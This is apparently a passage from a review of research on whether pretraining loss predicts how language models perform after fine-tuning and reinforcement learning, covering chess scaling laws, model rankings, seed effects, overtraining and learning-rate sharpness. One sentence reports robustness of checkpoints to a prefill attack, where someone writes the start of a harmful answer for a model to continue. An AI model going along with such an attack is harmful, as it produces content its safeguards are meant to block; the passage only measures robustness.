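Shen and colleagues chose chess because it let them repeat the whole training sequence many times and check every move. They wrote each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81 and pretrained models on games people played on the website Lichess. The ten model sizes ranged from 5 million to 1 billion weights, and the pretraining budgets differed by a factor of up to 1,000.

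For fine-tuning, the researchers used a pretrained model to propose several ways a position might continue, merged these into a tree, and wrote the tree out as a line of reasoning followed by the solution. This taught the models to list candidate moves before choosing one. The final stage, reinforcement learning, took a lot of compute, so they ran it on only four model sizes, from 20 to 680 million weights. They started from checkpoints at different stages of pretraining, which gave 36 combinations of size and checkpoint.

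To summarise each run, they fitted a straight line to the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt:

success rate = R + B (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀).

Here C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, C₀ is a fixed reference amount, R is the success rate at C₀, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. The line describes only the part of the curve before it flattens, so the fit uses puzzles of medium difficulty, which none of the models had mastered.

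Pretraining loss predicted R closely. The rank correlation between loss and success rate had a magnitude of 0.93 when C₀ was 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations and 0.99 when it was 10²⁰. Loss predicted success less well after fine-tuning alone. The slope B increased with the number of pretraining tokens, and its correlation with the logarithm of the token count was 0.84. Model size had a smaller effect. When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time, the fitted law predicted the missing run well from its pretraining loss.

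The law also implies that which of two models with the same loss performs better can depend on how much reinforcement learning follows. Suppose two such models should both solve 50 per cent of the puzzles at C₀, which is 10²⁰ operations, near the top of the range tested. One was trained on more tokens and gains 8 points for each tenfold increase in computation, while the other gains 5. Under the law, the model with the steeper slope solves 34 per cent of the puzzles at 10¹⁸ operations and the other solves 40 per cent. At 10²¹ operations, the model with the steeper slope leads by 58 per cent to 55.

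Reinforcement learning raised the rate of success within 16 attempts (pass@16) much less. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat, and more pretraining often improved it more than reinforcement learning did. The changes in the models' move probabilities suggest why. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely after fine-tuning. On hard puzzles, it sometimes made a very unlikely correct move more likely, but it also strengthened wrong moves. A model has a large advantage if the correct move is already among its most likely moves before reinforcement learning, and that depends on pretraining.

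To check the result outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a single language model with one billion weights on 200 billion tokens, 70 per cent of them mathematical web text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens, fine-tuned each on worked solutions, and then ran reinforcement learning on about 25,000 mathematics problems. On 500 held-out problems, checkpoints with lower loss again did better after reinforcement learning, and the slope again rose with the logarithm of the token count. Only the length of pretraining varied, and most of the pretraining text was mathematical, so the result does not show that a low loss on general text prepares a model equally well for mathematics.

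### Ranking finished models

Developers choosing a model to download have to compare models that different companies trained on different text. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) proposed fine-tuning every model on a benchmark's own training examples before testing it. Some models were pretrained on more text resembling the test than others, and this fine-tuning should remove much of that advantage.

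They applied this to 24 benchmarks and 61 models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion weights. For each model and benchmark, they tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on validation data. They compared rankings by Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.78 means that the two rankings agree on 89 per cent of pairs.

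Fine-tuning made the benchmarks' rankings of the models more similar, raising the average τ between them from 0.52 to 0.76. To compare perplexity with benchmark scores, Zhang and colleagues collected text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen, and measured perplexity in bits per byte. The average τ between perplexity and benchmark rankings rose from 0.48 without fine-tuning to 0.74 with it. For pretrained models without instruction tuning, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted benchmark rankings after it, with a τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning tends to raise both benchmark scores and perplexity on general text.

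The largest of these models had 200 times as many weights as the smallest, so size may explain much of the agreement. After fine-tuning, a single factor accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in scores across models and benchmarks, and that factor rose with pretraining compute. Any measure that separates large, heavily trained models from small ones would rank most of the pairs correctly.

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, removed that advantage by keeping model size fixed. They trained 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each, changing the training objective, the mixture of sources or the way they filtered and labelled the text. They then fine-tuned the variants on three groups of tasks and checked how often each measure picked the better model in the 1,225 possible pairs.

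| Measure taken before fine-tuning | Commonsense questions | Questions with documents supplied | Questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on filling gaps | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on document questions after five solved examples | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Classifier combining five measures | 75% | 73% | 75% |

Choosing between models by ordinary perplexity was wrong more than 60 per cent of the time on every group, which is worse than chance. Few-shot scores, which come from prompting the model with solved examples, were much more accurate, but only when measured on the right task. The few-shot score on document questions predicted fine-tuned results on commonsense questions better than the few-shot score on commonsense questions did. The last row gives results on variants left out when fitting the classifier, averaged over 20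 random splits. Even this classifier was wrong about a quarter of the time, and the better predictors were all less reliable when two models' fine-tuned scores were close.

Perplexity chose the wrong model in two out of three pairs, so reversing its choices would give the right answer more often than not. The training objective is the likely reason. Some variants were trained to fill in hidden stretches of text, which earlier work had found helps fine-tuning, and others to predict the next word. Ordinary perplexity tests only next-word prediction, so it would favour the models trained on it. The 1,225 pairs also come from only 50 models, each appearing in 49 pairs, so they provide far less evidence than 1,225 independent comparisons would. The result is strong evidence against using perplexity to choose a training objective, but weaker evidence about models that were all trained to predict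 the next word.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers of the same size, with the same objective, text and length of pretraining. The models differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The artificial text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. It contained no coordinates, so the models had to infer the layout of the cities from these statements.

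Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test mixed the two groups, so a model could do well only if it had learned a single map of all the cities.

The final pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of each other, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.41. Only 15 of the 278 models got above 30 per cent, and just two of those were among the 27 models with the lowest loss, about as many as would be expected from picking 27 models at random. The median model correctly answered 89 per cent of new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning, so accuracy on those questions did not reveal the poor results on the mixed questions either.

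To find the cause, Yang and Park trained two weak models to imitate a strong one. Matching the strong model's internal representations, during further pretraining and then during fine-tuning, raised accuracy to 27 and 28 per cent. Matching its next-token probabilities instead made the predictions more alike but left accuracy at 7 per cent. This shows directly that two models can predict text almost identically and still respond very differently to fine-tuning.

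The setting exaggerates the effect, because the task was designed to need one shared map and the text gave the models little else to learn. Ordinary language models that differ only in their pretraining seed typically have similar loss and similar downstream results. But the imitation experiment also worked on two of the Pythia language models. At 160 million weights, copying a strong run's representations into a weak one raised accuracy on unfamiliar two-step questions from 26 to 40 per cent, compared with a control that copied the weak model's own representations.

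### When longer pretraining gives a worse fine-tuned model

Pretraining a model longer can lower its loss without bringing all the other improvements usually expected. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found such a case using public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned the checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for training assistants. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best results at following instructions, and they averaged over three runs.

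Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving on every benchmark up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the one at 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on ARC. Overall, it did no better than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this decline, which began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, "catastrophic overtraining", though that is a strong term for a loss of this size.

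The decline depended on the later training and on the model. When the checkpoints were fine-tuned to answer questions about pictures, scores on that task kept rising with pretraining, although scores on some general benchmarks, such as PIQA, fell. A version of OLMo with 7 billion weights showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because it had seen less text relative to its size. The smaller model had trained on about 2,500 tokens per weight when its decline began, while the larger one had reached only about 430 by the end and would need about 17 trillion tokens to match. Shen and colleagues' mathematics model was trained on 200 tokens per weight.

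### Growing sensitivity to changes in the weights

Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to progressive sensitivity, meaning that the same change to the weights does more damage the longer a model has trained. They could not test this cleanly on the public checkpoints because those came from one run in which the learning rate fell steadily, so later checkpoints had also trained at lower rates. They therefore trained new models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of every run.

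Adding a given amount of random noise to the weights raised perplexity on web text more for models with longer pretraining. At first the gain from extra pretraining outweighed this damage, but later the damage grew faster, so perplexity after the noise fell and then rose again as pretraining continued. With more noise, the turning point came earlier. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

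Even with the learning rate tuned for each model, long pretraining eventually made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting web text in four of the six fine-tuning tasks. In two, it made them worse at the new task. A smaller learning rate could limit the damage to the original abilities, but the models then often learned the new task less well.

They also proved the effect for a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². Adding noise of variance γ² to each weight afterwards raises the loss by 2dγ²σ for each learned feature, where d is the network's width. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the increase is 0.5σ. Learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and the noise raises it by 1, so the network is still better off. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.09 and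 the noise raises it by 0.15, so pretraining long enough to learn that feature improves the model before the noise but makes it worse afterwards.

Fine-tuning in this network can change only features that pretraining has already learned. Suppose a feature has strength 0.3 in the pretraining data and 1 in the new task. If the network never learned the feature, it adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the pretraining loss. If the network learned it and fine-tuning then moved it to 1, it adds (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49.

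The theorem is about forgetting, not performance on the new task. In the same network, a feature that pretraining missed stays at zero, which also hurts the new task, so longer pretraining should help fine-tuning. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why OLMo-1B got worse at following instructions. The experiments with noise and real text are better evidence for growing sensitivity than the linear network is.

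These findings do not necessarily contradict *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, in which training beyond convergence improved linear probes. Springer and colleagues point out that pretraining on web text rarely converges. The tests also differ, since a linear probe leaves the model's weights unchanged and so cannot cause forgetting.

### The learning rate at the end of pretraining

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) replied in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the number of tokens may not be the main cause of catastrophic overtraining. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model move into sharper regions of the loss landscape, where fine-tuning does more damage.

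Rofin and colleagues' best evidence comes from SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, two open models whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Much as Springer and colleagues had done, they added random noise to the weights of successive checkpoints and measured how much the predictions changed. This sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3-3B, the damage from fine-tuning rose at the same point. If the token count alone were responsible, both should have grown steadily throughout pretraining.

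The learning rate during fine-tuning also matters. In four models of about a billion weights, Rofin and colleagues found that a lower rate preserved more of the model's general abilities, even among versions with the same fine-tuning loss. They found that a larger step changes the representation in proportion to its size but lowers the loss by less than that proportion. Suppose a step of size s shifts the representation by s and lowers the fine-tuning loss by s − s²/2. A step of 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.375, a shift of 1.33 for each unit of improvement. A step of 1 lowers it by 0.5, a shift of 2 per unit. In a sharper region, where the loss falls by only s − 0.75s², the step of 0.5 produces a shift of 1.6 per unit. A sharper starting point therefore has the same effect as a larger learning rate, which is to shift the representation more for each unit of improvement.

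Rofin and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the falling learning rate causes the sharpness, and they studied mostly models of 1 to 3 billion weights. The results of Springer and colleagues are also hard to explain this way, because all their small models finished with a learning rate of zero, yet the longer runs produced more sensitive models. Both accounts may be right, since a longer run spends more steps at each low learning rate and so has more time to move into sharp regions.

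Lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining is also a standard way to reduce the pretraining loss, which creates a conflict for developers. The results of Watts and colleagues on the length of this final phase show the same conflict.

### Sudden swings between neighbouring checkpoints

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* reports changes in the OLMo 3 models that are much more erratic than a slow rise in sensitivity. It uses small tests that separate copying a pattern from doing the task. In one test, the prompt contains solved subtractions and additions whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on. The answer to the next problem breaks the sequence, so a model that continues the pattern gets it wrong.

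The model with 32 billion weights answered 81 per cent of these problems correctly after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Other tests showed similar swings. In one, the prompt listed facts about a historical figure without giving a name. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the model identified the person about 90 per cent of the time. But its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming the person's doctor, varied between 20 and 95 per cent at neighbouring checkpoints. The pretraining loss and the scores on ordinary benchmarks looked stable over the same period.

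The researchers ruled out some simple explanations for the swings. The swings remained when they measured the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers, so right-or-wrong scoring doesn't explain them. A single further training step hardly changed the results, even with a large learning rate. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. The researchers propose that a model of limited size can't keep every way of solving a problem, and that the text it trained on most recently determines which one prevails. When they continued pretraining on text chosen to favour real calculation in the counting test, the swings on that test settled down. This fits the explanation but covers only one test.

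Two checkpoints, one that had done well across the tests and one that had done badly, were trained further to see whether the swings in scores still mattered. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the stronger checkpoint, from 4.5 trillion tokens, scored 36.3 per cent on GPQA, and the weaker one, from 4.9 trillion, scored 29.8 per cent. After general post-training, the earlier checkpoint was also more robust (53 against 21 per cent) to an attack in which someone writes the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. Checkpoints from the final stages of training did better on mathematics but no better on GPQA.

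The researchers chose these two checkpoints because they expected them to differ, and GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so chance could account for some of the gap. However, the earlier checkpoint still came first when they sampled more checkpoints nearby. A developer would have trouble using the method for an arbitrary task because the same checkpoint often copied patterns on one dataset and generalised on another. Even for two sets of film reviews, the correlation was only 0.43. The later training was fine-tuning on worked solutions, so the result doesn't directly contradict the finding that loss predicts success after reinforcement learning.

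### How quickly a checkpoint learns

*No Second Run* reports a small post-training test on 23 checkpoints of its 30-billion-weight model, using a fixed mixture of 6.3 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instructions. The test compared benchmark scores before and after post-training, not pretraining loss.

Scores before fine-tuning sometimes leveled off while further pretraining was still improving scores after fine-tuning. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens of pretraining, the average score before fine-tuning hovered around 61, but the average after fine-tuning rose from 65.3 to 66.8. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, the average before fine-tuning again stayed roughly level, while the average after it rose from 70.5 to 72.9. The two averages cover different benchmarks, so only their trends are comparable.

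The order of the checkpoints also changed after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning was 0.80 among 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 among ten later ones. In the earlier group, the checkpoint that ranked first before fine-tuning ranked third afterwards, and the one that ranked sixth became first. The team fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so small differences between neighbours may be due to chance. The later group also covers a much narrower range of scores, which lowers the rank correlation.

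Unlike OLMo-1B, this model kept gaining from longer pretraining after fine-tuning. The learning rate stayed constant throughout those stages, as Rofin and colleagues' explanation would require. The model had reached fewer than 400 tokens per weight, so a limit that depends on the amount of text would not have applied yet either.

*No Second Run* also defines a measure called learning aptitude. The team fine-tunes a model on data from one domain and fits the line

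score = b + k log₁₀(N/N₀),

where N is the amount of fine-tuning data and N₀ is the amount at the first measurement. The form is the same as Shen and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning. Suppose one model has b = 40 and k = 5 and another has b = 35 and k = 10. They draw level after a tenfold increase in data, and to reach a score of 50, the first needs 100 times the initial amount and the second only about 32 times. So far, the team has used the measure to compare different models and leaves its use on checkpoints of a single run for future work. They report that a model with a lower starting score and a steeper line can eventually overtake one that started higher.

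### How far apart the models were

Much of the disagreement follows from what each study varied, and by how much.

| Study | What differed between the models | Largest difference | Did a lower loss go with better results after further training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, chess | Size and length of pretraining | 34 times the weights | Yes, rank correlation up to 0.99 |
| Shen and colleagues, mathematics | Length only | 20 times the tokens | Yes |
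| Zhang and colleagues | Size, developer and data | 200 times the weights | Yes, on about 89% of pairs of pretrained models |
| Zeng and colleagues | Data and training objective | Same size | No, on 33 to 38% of pairs |
| Yang and Park | Random seed | Same size, data and length | Weakly, correlation −0.41 |
| Springer and colleagues, OLMo-1B | Length, with a falling learning rate | 1.3 times the tokens | No |
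| *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* | Length only | 1.1 times the tokens | No, the loss hardly differed |

For OLMo-1B, the table compares the checkpoints at 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens. Pretraining loss ranked the models well after post-training when they differed by a factor of 20 or more in weights or tokens, but it was a weak or misleading guide when they were the same size or had nearly the same amount of pretraining. As Tay and colleagues argued, developers mostly choose between models that are similar in one of these ways.

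The small models that Springer and colleagues trained don't fit this division. The amount of pretraining varied by a factor of 32, and perplexity after fine-tuning still fell and then rose. These models differ in their number of tokens per weight, which reached about 4,000 for the model with 30 million weights, and in how they were tested. Springer and colleagues measured perplexity on web text after fine-tuning, which shows how much of its original training a model has lost. Shen and colleagues tested their models on the same kind of puzzle that the later training had taught, so forgetting everything else would not have hurt the results. A low pretraining loss may therefore be a better guide to how well a model can learn a new task than to how much it will keep of what it learned before.
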